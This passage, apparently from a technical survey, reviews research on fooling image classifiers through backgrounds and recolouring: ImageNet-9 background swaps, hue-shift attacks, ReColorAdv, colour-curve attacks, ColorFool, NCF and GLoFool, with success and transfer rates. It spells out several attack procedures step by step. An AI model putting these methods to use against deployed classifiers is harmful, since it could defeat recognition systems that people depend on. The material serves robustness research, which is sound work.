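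Croce and colleagues also made a separate frame for each picture without using gradients. Their usual method of repainting random squares worked badly because few squares fit inside a narrow frame, so they designed a different way to choose the pixels.

### Using context and being overridden by it

A border around a picture of a dog can determine the classifier's label, even though it contains no information about the dog. This differs from relying on context, which is often sensible. A blurred shape on open water is more likely to be a ship than a truck, and people use such clues too. Context becomes a problem when it outweighs clear evidence from the object.

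A model's score can stay the same when one plain background is swapped for another, yet still be vulnerable to an attack on the background pixels. In the six-pixel linear model, let the first two pixels be the object and the other four the background, with background weights of 1, −1, 2 and −2. These weights add up to zero, so replacing a plain grey background with a plain white one does not change the score. But an attacker who starts from mid-grey and sets each background pixel separately can lower the score by 3, five times the margin of 0.6.

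To measure how much a model uses context in ordinary pictures, researchers therefore remove, swap or randomly damage backgrounds instead of optimising them.

### Swapped backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the best-known test of how classifiers use backgrounds. It sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, with 450 test pictures per class. They made several versions of each picture, including some with the object removed using bounding boxes or GrabCut. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain useful information about the class.

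To find out whether ordinary networks use this information, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class (Mixed-Same) or of a random class (Mixed-Rand). Pasting leaves rough edges in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the BG-gap, isolates the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 percentage points. One trained on a larger set of pictures from the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of training pictures nor ImageNet's finer classes explained much of the difference between the two networks' gaps.

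They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network output the background's class. This number depends heavily on how many backgrounds the search tries. If it tried all 3,600 test backgrounds from the other eight classes, and each one independently fooled the network on only one object in 1,700, about 88% of objects would still have at least one that worked. The success rate of a single background is more informative. The most effective insect background made the network label up to 52% of other objects "insect", but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

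These backgrounds are ordinary scenes that contain real evidence for another class, so the result is about misleading context. Unlike the border results, it does not show that meaningless pixels can override the object.

Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the network needs the background for about 35% of pictures, because it classifies the original correctly but fails when the same object appears on a random background. Some of these failures probably come from the cutting and pasting, since pasting an object onto a background of its own class lowered the same network's accuracy from 96.3% to 89.9%.

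### Noise on the object and on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided pasting by adding random noise to one region at a time. They had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, a collection called RIVAL10. For each of about 5,000 test pictures, they used seven noise levels, with a standard deviation from 30/255 to 210/255, and ten random draws per level and region. They then computed relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

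RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā their average. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, RFS is 0.2 / (2 × 0.3), or about 0.33. The division allows a fair comparison between models that tolerate noise well and models that do not. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

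Equal noise per pixel gives a large background more total noise. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same L2 size in both regions and got similar results. This correction works better for random noise than for an optimised attack, because spreading random noise of a fixed L2 size over more pixels does not increase its typical effect on a linear score.

On average, the models were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but this varied by class. Maps of the important pixels highlighted water and coasts for some ships, and twigs and branches for some birds. Transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets stayed about the same.

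Surprisingly, ResNets trained on adversarial examples had the lowest RFS of all the groups. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that this training did not reduce the BG-gap. Training a network to resist small optimised changes evidently does not reduce its reliance on context, which is further evidence that these are separate weaknesses.

### Has dependence on backgrounds fallen?

Stronger models tend to depend less on backgrounds, but recent tests still find a clear effect. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), three encoders trained on captioned pictures had BG-gaps of 11.1 to 12.1 points on ImageNet-9. The classifiers on top of these encoders learned from ImageNet-9, so the best comparison is with the 2020 networks trained on the same nine classes. Those networks had gaps of 12.6 to 22.0 points, and the new encoders improve only slightly on the best of them.

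In *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig ran a finer test on 35 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each combination by how differently ten classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most closely related combinations to the least related, and it fell for every model. Given only the background, six representative models correctly predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time, far more often than by chance.

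Bersch and colleagues examined errors inside one transformer, ViT-B/16. In some errors, many of the tiles still pointed to the correct class, but the token that collects information for the final answer moved away from it in the last layer. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that used the position of the evidence to choose between the top two answers raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to tune it. In the more common kind of error, few tiles pointed to the object, so combining the evidence badly explains only part of the problem.

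In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) tested a more restricted version of Xiao and colleagues' worst-case search. Li paired each of eight kinds of object with one kind of background, using no kind of background twice, and chose the pairing on which 20 classifiers did worst. It included aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested other classifiers on new photographs, excluding classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably when the object was put back onto its own background. The remaining 14 classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the chosen one.

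This drop of 6.6 points is a better guide to the effect of ordinary misleading backgrounds than the 87.5% from 2020, because it comes from one fixed rule that has to work for every picture. Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy generally lost less. Among the 20 held-out classifiers, those trained on more than the standard ImageNet data lost 4.6 points and the rest lost 7.2, measured against the average of all combinations. But only five classifiers had the extra data, and they may also differ from the others in other ways.

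Vision-language models also use backgrounds. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that removing the background helped these models when the object was clear, but that the background could provide useful cues when the object was masked. Blurring the background worked best because it reduced the distraction and kept some of the context.

*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) compared vision language models with people on animations of a figure miming an action. A matching background greatly improved the models' answers, and a misleading one made most models do much worse. Whatever the background, people scored nearly perfectly on multiple-choice questions and at least 89.5% when they answered in their own words.

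## Attacks that recolour the whole image with one rule

A colour function changes the object and the background alike. Changing all pixels of one colour in the same way weakens the attack somewhat, but people can usually still recognise an object in the wrong colours.

### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, convert the image to HSV, add one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leave the value unchanged. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so a hue shifted past 1 starts again from 0, while saturation is clipped to the range 0 to 1. For example, a dull red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) has hue 0, saturation 0.5 and value 0.8. Adding a third to its hue and 0.25 to its saturation turns it into a strong green, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2).

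The attack needs no gradients or scores, only the network's label:

1. Pick a hue shift at random from the whole colour wheel.
2. Pick a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and i/1000, where i is the number of trials so far.
3. Recolour the picture and stop if the network's label is wrong.
4. Otherwise try again, up to 1,000 times.

Large saturation shifts make a picture look grey or garish, so the attack starts with none and widens the range slowly.

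On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ noise fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class on VGG16, it succeeded 35.4% of the time, so on average it could make the network assign an image to about three of the nine wrong classes.

The first trial, which changes only the hue, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of pictures. A random hue change therefore usually leaves the label unchanged, and most of the attack's success comes from having 1,000 tries to find a colour shift that changes it. The attack chooses only two numbers, so 1,000 trials cover the possibilities fairly well. If they all fail on a picture, it probably has few adversarial colour shifts. A failed PGD attack is much weaker evidence that few adversarial changes exist, because it searches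 over thousands of separate pixel values.

Hosseini and Poovendran chose this rule because human vision has a "shape bias", meaning that people sort objects by shape more than by colour. People still recognise a blue frog as a frog, so a good classifier should too. Hosseini and Poovendran cite earlier evidence that ImageNet networks also have a shape bias, but their result shows that an attacker can still change the label by choosing the colours.

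The argument works well for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs, ships and trucks, but less well for ImageNet, which has classes such as "green lizard", "lemon" and "orange". If an attack turns a green lizard brown, it is no longer obvious that "green lizard" is the right answer.

HSV also doesn't fully separate colour from shape, although the attack is designed as if it did. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue values, so pure blue and pure yellow both have a value of 1, although yellow looks much brighter. A standard greyscale conversion gives them about 0.11 and 0.89. Removing all the saturation from a pure red sign with white lettering turns the red white, so the lettering disappears. So even with the value fixed, the attack can change the light-dark contrast that makes a shape visible, and its success can't be attributed to hue alone.

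### From two numbers to a lattice of colours

*Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) multiplies each pixel's red, green and blue values by a 3 by 3 matrix and adds three constants. Simple changes of brightness and contrast are special cases of this rule. The attack takes gradient steps on these 12 numbers instead of on the pixels. It measures the size of the change by comparing the matrix with the one that leaves every colour unchanged, or by comparing the original and altered images with SSIM, a standard score for structural similarity.

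Chen and colleagues can also divide the image into segments by assigning each pixel to the nearest of several preset colours, then give each segment its own matrix. They point out that if every pixel were its own segment, the attack would be equivalent to ordinary pixel noise. Segmenting by colour is more restrictive, because pixels of the same colour always fall into the same segment. At most, it allows the attack to change each colour independently.

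ReColorAdv, the attack from Laidlaw and Feizi's paper introducing colour functions, searches for such a function directly. It stores the function on a lattice, a regular three-dimensional grid of colours, and gives each lattice point an adjustable new colour. It maps colours between lattice points by trilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding cell.

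Suppose the lattice has a single axis with points at 0.4 and 0.6, and the attack moves the first up by 0.02 and the second down by 0.04. A pixel at 0.45 is a quarter of the way from the first point to the second, so it shifts by 0.75 × 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005, to 0.455. With three axes, the same calculation uses eight points instead of two.

Two restrictions keep the picture recognisable. The first limits how far each lattice point may move along each colour axis. In RGB, the limit is 0.1 per channel, about 25/255, which is roughly three times the common L∞ budget. In CIELUV, it is 0.06 of each axis's range, which is 6 units of lightness. Laidlaw and Feizi state a limit of 3 units for the two colour coordinates, explaining that people notice changes in colour more than in lightness. But the conversion formula in the same appendix divides these coordinates by 200, so a limit of 0.06 allows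 12 units. If the experiments followed the formula, the attack could change colour more than lightness, the opposite of what Laidlaw and Feizi intended.

The second restriction is a penalty for moving neighbouring lattice points differently, so that if greens become lighter, yellow-greens do too. The attack minimises

max( Z(true class) − highest other Z, 0 ) + λ · (sum over neighbouring lattice points of the distance between their shifts)

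where Z is a logit and λ is 0.05. The first term is the true class's margin over its strongest rival. It reaches zero when the label is about to change, and after that the attack only makes the function smoother. The printed formula has the two logits the wrong way round, which would give every correctly classified picture a loss of zero and leave the attack nothing to do.

Laidlaw and Feizi considered a different smoothness rule, under which similar colours must be changed to similar new colours. On its own, that rule would allow the attack to turn every colour into the same one and erase the picture. Requiring similar colours to have similar shifts avoids this problem.

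ReColorAdv uses PGD to solve the optimisation problem. At each step, it divides each pixel's gradient among the eight lattice points around the pixel's colour, in proportion to their weights, and adds up these contributions over the whole image. It then moves the lattice points and clips any that have moved beyond the allowed limit. After 300 steps, it keeps the version with the lowest objective value.

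The CIELUV lattice has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. The attack therefore has many more adjustable numbers than ordinary PGD, and most of the restriction comes from the bounds and the smoothness penalty. The lattice still makes very close colours change in similar ways, because its points are about 6.5 units apart. This constraint matters more for a 299 × 299 image, which has 89,401 pixels, or more than five per lattice point.

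The lattice spacing also affects how the result looks. With finer spacing along the lightness axis, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi used only 16 steps of lightness to prevent this.

### Accuracy under ReColorAdv, with and without colour

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked two ResNet-32 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. One took the images in colour, and the other converted every image to greyscale first, both in training and during the attack.

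| Attack | Accuracy, colour network | Accuracy, greyscale network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| ReColorAdv in RGB | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| ReColorAdv in CIELUV | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| L∞ noise, budget 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Faint noise does slightly more damage than recolouring, even though it can change each pixel value by only a third as much as the RGB attack can.

The paper concludes that the attack is stronger in CIELUV than in RGB, but part of the difference may come from the bounds, which allow different changes in the two spaces. Another comparison in the paper covers more colour spaces, and its figures match those for 100 steps instead of 300.

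| Colour function | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, a separate function for each axis | 8.4% |
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, a separate function for each channel | 9.3% |
| YPbPr, a format for video signals | 2.6% |
| An approximation of HSV | 2.1% |

The better argument for CIELUV is that the pictures look more natural, since it is not the strongest choice here. On this network, three simple curves, one for each RGB channel, lower accuracy nearly as much as a full three-dimensional function. Accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points higher with the curves, even though they can't make the new red value depend on how green a pixel is.

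The greyscale network does not receive hue or saturation, so the attack can only fool it by changing brightness. The attack still lowers its accuracy by 84 percentage points, which shows that changing brightness is enough for a successful colour attack. Greyscale conversion is therefore a poor defence, and it also lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by 4 points.

The attack recolours the picture before it is converted to greyscale, so the change in brightness can depend on the original hue. For example, if a red bird and the green leaves behind it would have the same grey value, the attack can make all reds lighter and all greens darker, which creates an edge between them in the greyscale picture. The result therefore does not show that simply brightening or darkening the picture would be enough. It also does not show that hue is unimportant to the colour network, because an attack on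 that network can use hue, brightness or both, and the accuracy figures do not separate their effects.

### Adding a little free noise

Laidlaw and Feizi have a short proof that a brightness change followed by faint noise can produce pictures that neither can produce alone.

Take a greyscale picture with at least two pixels. The noise attacker may change each pixel by up to ε₁. The brightness attacker may multiply the whole picture by one factor c between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. The theorem requires at least one pixel, say x₂, to be brighter than ε₁/ε₂. For the proof, multiply every pixel by 1 − ε₂ and then add ε₁ to the first one:

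x′ = ( (1 − ε₂)x₁ + ε₁, (1 − ε₂)x₂, …, (1 − ε₂)xₙ )

The combined attack can make this picture. Noise alone can't, because the second pixel has changed by ε₂x₂, which is more than ε₁. Brightness alone can't either, because matching the second pixel requires c = 1 − ε₂, which would make the first pixel (1 − ε₂)x₁, without the extra ε₁.

With ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1, some pixel must be brighter than 0.3. The four-pixel picture from the beginning, (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.95), meets this condition. Darkening it by a tenth gives (0.18, 0.45, 0.45, 0.855), and raising the first pixel by 0.03 gives (0.21, 0.45, 0.45, 0.855). The second pixel has changed by 0.05, which exceeds the noise attacker's limit of 0.03. The first pixel is now brighter and the second darker, which is impossible when every pixel is multiplied by the same factor.

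The paper states the theorem for any set of starting pictures, but the proof works only for a set with one picture. With a larger set, noise or a brightness change might produce x′ from another picture in the set, or x′ might itself be in the set.

The theorem shows that the combined T(x) is larger, but not that the extra images fool a network. Tests on the undefended CIFAR-10 networks can't settle this, because faint noise alone reduces their accuracy to zero. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore varied both budgets and measured the change with LPIPS, the distance based on a network's internal features. For a given error rate, a combination of recolouring and noise had the lowest LPIPS distance, so using both can make an attack less visible by this measure, as well as stronger.

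### Curves from photo editing

ReColorAdv's lattice holds 49,152 adjustable numbers in CIELUV, and it would be hard for anyone to describe in words what they do to a picture. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, used something much simpler, the colour curve found in photo editors such as Photoshop. Their attack, ACE, divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and gives each piece a number θ, which says how much the output rises across it. A value x in piece k becomes

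F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θₖ

The θs are never negative and add up to 1. If they all equal 1/K, the image stays the same. With K = 4 and θ = (0.15, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20), for instance, a value of 0.4 lies in the second piece and becomes 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.36. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.62. This curve increases contrast by darkening the darker midtones and brightening the lighter ones.

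Such a curve leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and never reverses the order of two values in a channel. Unlike an unrestricted colour function, it can't produce a photographic negative, for example.

ACE uses 64 pieces. It minimises the true class's margin plus a penalty on the squared distance of each θ from 1/K, so it has no hard limit on the size of the change. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a hard limit and calls the new version AdvCF. AdvCF keeps every θ between 1/K and ε/K, then divides each by their sum. The steepest part of the curve can therefore be at most ε times as steep as the flattest. An ε of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and most of the ImageNet experiments used 16.

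Researchers can control the attacker's freedom by changing the limit. The success rate rose with ε and with the number of pieces. Using 8 pieces instead of 64 reduced the running time by 25% and the success rate by 15%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to find the curves by random search. This was much weaker than the gradient attack, even with ten times as many trials as the gradient attack had steps. Adding more pieces made the search harder, and the trial and error that works for two numbers fails with 64.

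Each paper compared its attack with ReColorAdv on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with Inception v3 as the target, but the two comparisons produced opposite rankings.

| Paper | Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Success after transfer to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | ACE | 93.2% | 16.4% |
| ACE | ReColorAdv, original settings | 79.3% | 4.5% |
| ACE | ReColorAdv, looser bounds | 89.2% | 15.6% |
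| AdvCF | AdvCF | 88.7% | 35.8% |
| AdvCF | ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 36.8% |

The size of the changes explains much of this. In L2 distance, ACE's changes were equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 20/255, compared with 9/255 for ReColorAdv at its original settings. With looser bounds, ReColorAdv reached about 23/255 and was nearly as effective as ACE. In the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the attacks so that they transferred about equally well, which required tripling ReColorAdv's original bound in CIELUV. The two kinds of attack are about equally strong when allowed changes of similar size, and neither paper shows that one is better under any fixed, shared bound.

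The transfer rates of ACE and AdvCF are also hard to compare, because ACE's rates include only the images that both networks classified the same way before the attack, and the two attacks limit the curve differently.

The attacker therefore loses little by using the simple curve, which is consistent with the small difference between separate and joint RGB functions on CIFAR-10. The simple curve also makes the attack easy to repeat by hand, since anyone with a photo editor can copy it.

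Optimising the colour filter lowered accuracy far more than applying an ordinary one. When Zhao and colleagues applied two popular Instagram filters without any attack, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 86.2% with one and to 87.8% with the other. They then ran AdvCF with an extra term that pulled the result towards the same filtered pictures. Accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%, although the pictures kept the style of the filters.

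The recoloured pictures also survived common clean-up steps better than pictures with faint noise. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removed much of the noise, but a colour curve adds no fine pattern for them to remove. Greyscale conversion undid more of the colour attacks. ReColorAdv survived it best, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the attack changing brightness more than colour.

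Greyscale conversion can stop an attacker who does not expect it, but is of little use against one who does. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, where it failed, Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a network that included the conversion, so the attack could adapt to it. Zhao and colleagues made their pictures without taking the conversion into account and applied it afterwards.

AdvCF also works on other tasks, including scene classification. One intended use is to stop software from identifying the kind of place shown in photographs that people post online. On 600 photographs from 60 kinds of privacy-sensitive place, AdvCF fooled four scene classifiers 98.0% to 99.8% of the time when it had access to the classifier. When the altered photographs were tested on a different classifier, the rate fell to between 38% and 79%. A user who doesn't know which classifier a website runs can expect a success rate closer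 to this lower range.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) repeated the hue and saturation attack on ImageNet, again with up to 1,000 trials per picture, against a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ noise. The attack succeeded on 14.2% of 2,966 pictures, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues on about 90% of the pictures the network classified correctly.

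The choice of pictures probably accounts for part of this difference. Fazlija and colleagues started with the pictures in each class that the network classified correctly with the highest confidence, then removed any that looked edited. These pictures have the largest margins and are the hardest to attack, so the 14.2% is likely to be lower than the rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The study does not show how much lower.

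They also gave the successful pictures to four networks that had no adversarial training.

| Network | Accuracy on the original pictures | Accuracy on the recoloured pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Swin-L | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| DeiT-B | 98.8% | 93.1% |

Most of the recoloured pictures (92.4%) fooled none of the four networks. A hue that misleads one network rarely misleads another, so most of these errors reflect what one network learned about colour rather than a general difficulty with the picture. The table does not show that the transformers are robust to recolouring, because the attack searched for the worst hue for the first network. A search on ViT-B/16 itself might find a different hue that fools it.

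Other recent tests recolour pictures at random. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes shifting the hue by up to half the colour wheel in either direction and multiplying the saturation by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Random changes measure how a model copes with typical recolouring, and can make it look far safer than a search would. One random hue fooled the CIFAR-10 network from 2018 on about 14% of pictures, while the full search fooled it on nearly all of them.

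Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured how much a network relies on colour in unattacked images. They rotated the hue of ImageNet pictures by fixed angles, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-34 dropped sharply at some angles. Converting the pictures to greyscale lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 62.4%. The network therefore uses colour, but it still classifies most pictures correctly without it.

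They then trained a second ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The new network kept its accuracy at every hue angle, and greyscale conversion lowered it only from 69.7% to 64.6%. It also relied more on shape when a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

This result fits Hosseini and Poovendran's expectation that a classifier that relies on shape should tolerate odd colours. However, the shape bias may not have caused the tolerance, because the event-camera network never received any colour information and may have passed on its insensitivity to colour directly. The new network handles recoloured images better but is 4.2 points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Kihara and colleagues did not search for the most damaging colour function, so how well the network would withstand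 ReColorAdv or a colour curve is unknown.

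## Recolouring chosen objects, and whether people notice

A single colour function has to treat a face and a car alike. People accept a car in almost any colour but notice green skin at once, so an attacker who wants the picture to look natural may do better to recolour different objects differently. If the masks m₁ to m_K divide the picture into K regions, the altered picture is

x′ = m₁ ⊙ f₁(x) + m₂ ⊙ f₂(x) + … + m_K ⊙ f_K(x)

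Each region has its own colour function f, with its own limits, so two pixels of the same colour can change differently if they belong to different objects. This gives the attacker more freedom than one global function would.

### Hand-written limits for familiar colours

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro) first uses a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. It treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive because viewers expect certain colours there. The attack works in CIELAB, where *a* runs from green (−128) to red (127) and *b* from blue (−128) to yellow (127). It keeps lightness unchanged and adds one number to *a* and another to *b* for every pixel in a region.

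| Region | Limit on *a* | Limit on *b* |
|---|---|---|
| People | no change | no change |
| Vegetation | must end on the green side | must end on the yellow side |
| Sky and water | must end on the green side | must end on the blue side |
| Everything else | any shift | any shift |

Suppose the *a* values of a lawn run from −40 to −10 and its *b* values from 20 to 50. The attack may then shift *a* by −88 to +10 and *b* by −20 to +77, which keeps every pixel's *a* value between −128 and 0 and its *b* value between 0 and 127. These loose limits allow a quarter of the colour plane, so the lawn could turn vivid yellow.

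For each trial, the attack draws the colour shifts at random and multiplies them by n/N, where n is the trial number and N is the maximum number of trials, so early trials change the image little. The attack stops when the classifier first gives a wrong label, and it needs no gradients or scores. As printed, the formula applies one shift to all the non-sensitive regions, so the colours of a red car and the grey wall behind it change by the same amount.

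Protecting the sensitive regions lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. On 3,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack changed ResNet-50's label 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% when any region could take any colour. Most pictures presumably contain enough other material to recolour.

### Colours from real photographs

*Natural Color Fool*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, replaces the hand-written limits with a library of colours from photographs. For each of 150 kinds of object and surface, the library holds 20 typical colour distributions. The attack, NCF, works as follows:

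1. Segment the picture and draw one distribution from the library for each kind of object in it.
2. Mix these distributions in proportion to the area of each object, which gives target colours for the whole picture.
3. Work out a colour change that gives the picture the target's average colour and spread.
4. Do this for 50 random draws and keep the one that works best against a substitute model.
5. Refine the colour change with 15 gradient steps on the substitute.
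6. Repeat everything ten times and keep the best result.

The colour change in step 3 is

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′

where μ is the picture's average colour, μ′ is the target's, and T is a 3 by 3 matrix that adjusts how much the colours vary around the average. With a single colour channel, T would be the target's standard deviation divided by the picture's. If the picture has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target has 0.4 and 0.2, then T is 2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a value of 0.6 becomes 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. In step 5, no entry of T may move by more than 0.2.

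NCF applies the same T and the same averages to every pixel, so it uses one colour function for the whole picture despite the segmentation. The objects only influence which target colours it tries. It can't recolour a blue car without also recolouring a sky of the same blue.

Together, the gradient steps and the repeats raised the share of pictures on which NCF fooled Inception v3 from 51.6% to 83.8%.

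### Letting a network choose the colours

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), introduce cAdv, an attack that recolours a picture using a network trained to colour greyscale photographs. The network receives only the picture's lightness and its original colours at a few positions, called hints. cAdv uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the recoloured picture fools the classifier.

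To keep the result realistic, cAdv groups the pixels into eight clusters by colour and takes its hints from clusters where the colouring network's predictions have low entropy, meaning that one colour has most of the probability. If the network gives grass a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being brown, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives ten colours equal probability for a shirt, the entropy is 2.3. The grass therefore tends to stay green while the shirt can change, and nobody has to list the colour-sensitive objects in advance.

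A drawback of cAdv is that no one can write down T(x), the set of pictures it may produce. Zhao and colleagues object that cAdv sets no bound on its colours and controls them only indirectly, through the number and position of the hints. So if cAdv fails on a picture, it is hard to tell which colour changes the classifier has withstood.

### A global filter, then widening local shifts

Agarla and Cavallaro, in *GLoFool* (2024), combine global and local changes. At each iteration, the attack applies six photo filters to the original picture in random order and at random strengths: contrast, saturation, a brightness curve, sharpening, vibrance and sepia. It then divides the picture into regions, about 52 on average, and shifts each region's *a* and *b* values in a random direction. At iteration n, the largest shift is

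d = c · n / 1500

With c = 128, the limit is 12.8 at iteration 150 and 128 at the last iteration. GLoFool has no list of sensitive objects and stops early to keep the colours natural. One version, GLoFool-Q, uses weaker filters and c = 64 for better-looking pictures. The other, GLoFool-T, uses stronger filters and c = 128, and keeps the third adversarial picture it finds instead of the first, so that the picture is more likely to fool other networks.

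On ResNet-18, the stronger filters alone fooled the network on 89.5% of pictures and the local shifts alone on 93.8%. Together they fooled it on 99.6%, and a successful combined attack took 82 iterations on average, compared with 358 for the shifts alone.

### Success on the same networks

Yuan and colleagues compared six colour attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that each network misclassified when the attacks were made on ResNet-18. SAE is Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue and saturation attack.

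| Attack | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| SAE | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| ACE | 99.4% | 26.0% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| NCF | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

All six attacks nearly always succeed on the network they were made on, but their success on other networks varies widely. These rates include pictures that the networks get wrong even without an attack, and the first row gives the share of such pictures. For example, ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S, a transformer, is only 3.4 points above that network's rate in the first row.

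Agarla and Cavallaro used pictures from the same collection but counted a success only when the attack changed the network's original answer, so their transfer rates are lower. For example, ColorFool attacks made on ResNet-18 transferred to Inception v3 16.1% of the time in their test and 28.1% of the time in Yuan and colleagues' test, where Inception v3 already misclassified 19.2% of the unaltered pictures. The next table gives Agarla and Cavallaro's results for attacks made on ResNet-18 and on ConvNeXt-L, a newer and more accurate convolutional network, with DeiT-B as the unseen network in both cases.

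| Attack | Made on ResNet-18: success there | Transfer to DeiT-B | Made on ConvNeXt-L: success there | Transfer to DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 6.8% | 50.7% | 25.9% |
| NCF | 92.7% | 32.7% | 56.8% | 36.4% |
| GLoFool-Q | 93.6% | 11.3% | 64.2% | 24.7% |
| GLoFool-T | 99.6% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 48.3% |

ConvNeXt-L is much harder to fool, except for GLoFool-T. But the pictures that do result from attacking it usually transfer better.

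### Why large, smooth changes transfer

The size of the colour change explains much of this pattern, because a larger change is more likely to cross the decision boundary of a network the attacker has never seen. ColorFool and GLoFool widen their search until the label changes, so they stop early on an easy network and make larger changes on a hard one. When the target changed from ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt-L, the average colour difference (Delta E) rose from 27 to 44 for ColorFool and from 25 to 34 for GLoFool-T, and their transfer to DeiT-B more than tripled. NCF always draws from the same library; its average colour difference stayed at about 35, and its transfer hardly changed.

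Shamsabadi and colleagues offer another explanation. An attack that follows one network's gradients for many steps becomes fitted to that network's peculiarities, whereas random colour changes do not. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, ColorFool fooled Inception v3 on only 60.2% of pictures, compared with 88.7% for their gradient-based colour-curve attack, AdvCF. Yet ColorFool transferred to ResNet-50 slightly more often, at 41.6% against 35.8%. This is consistent with the explanation, though the two attacks also recolour pictures in different ways.

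Smoothness is not necessary for transfer. Zhao and colleagues also tuned ordinary L∞ noise until it transferred about as well as the colour attacks. With a budget of 16/255, twice the common one, it fooled ResNet-50 on 34.5% of pictures. On AlexNet, an older network, it succeeded on only 30.1%, compared with 56.5% to 69.6% for the colour attacks. Large colour changes do not always transfer either. One example is the random hue attack tested by Fazlija and colleagues.

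### Why they survive filtering

Smoothness has a clearer benefit against filters such as blurring, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Noise that alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 nearly cancels in the average, but a shift of 0.10 across a whole wall remains 0.10 except at the wall's edges.

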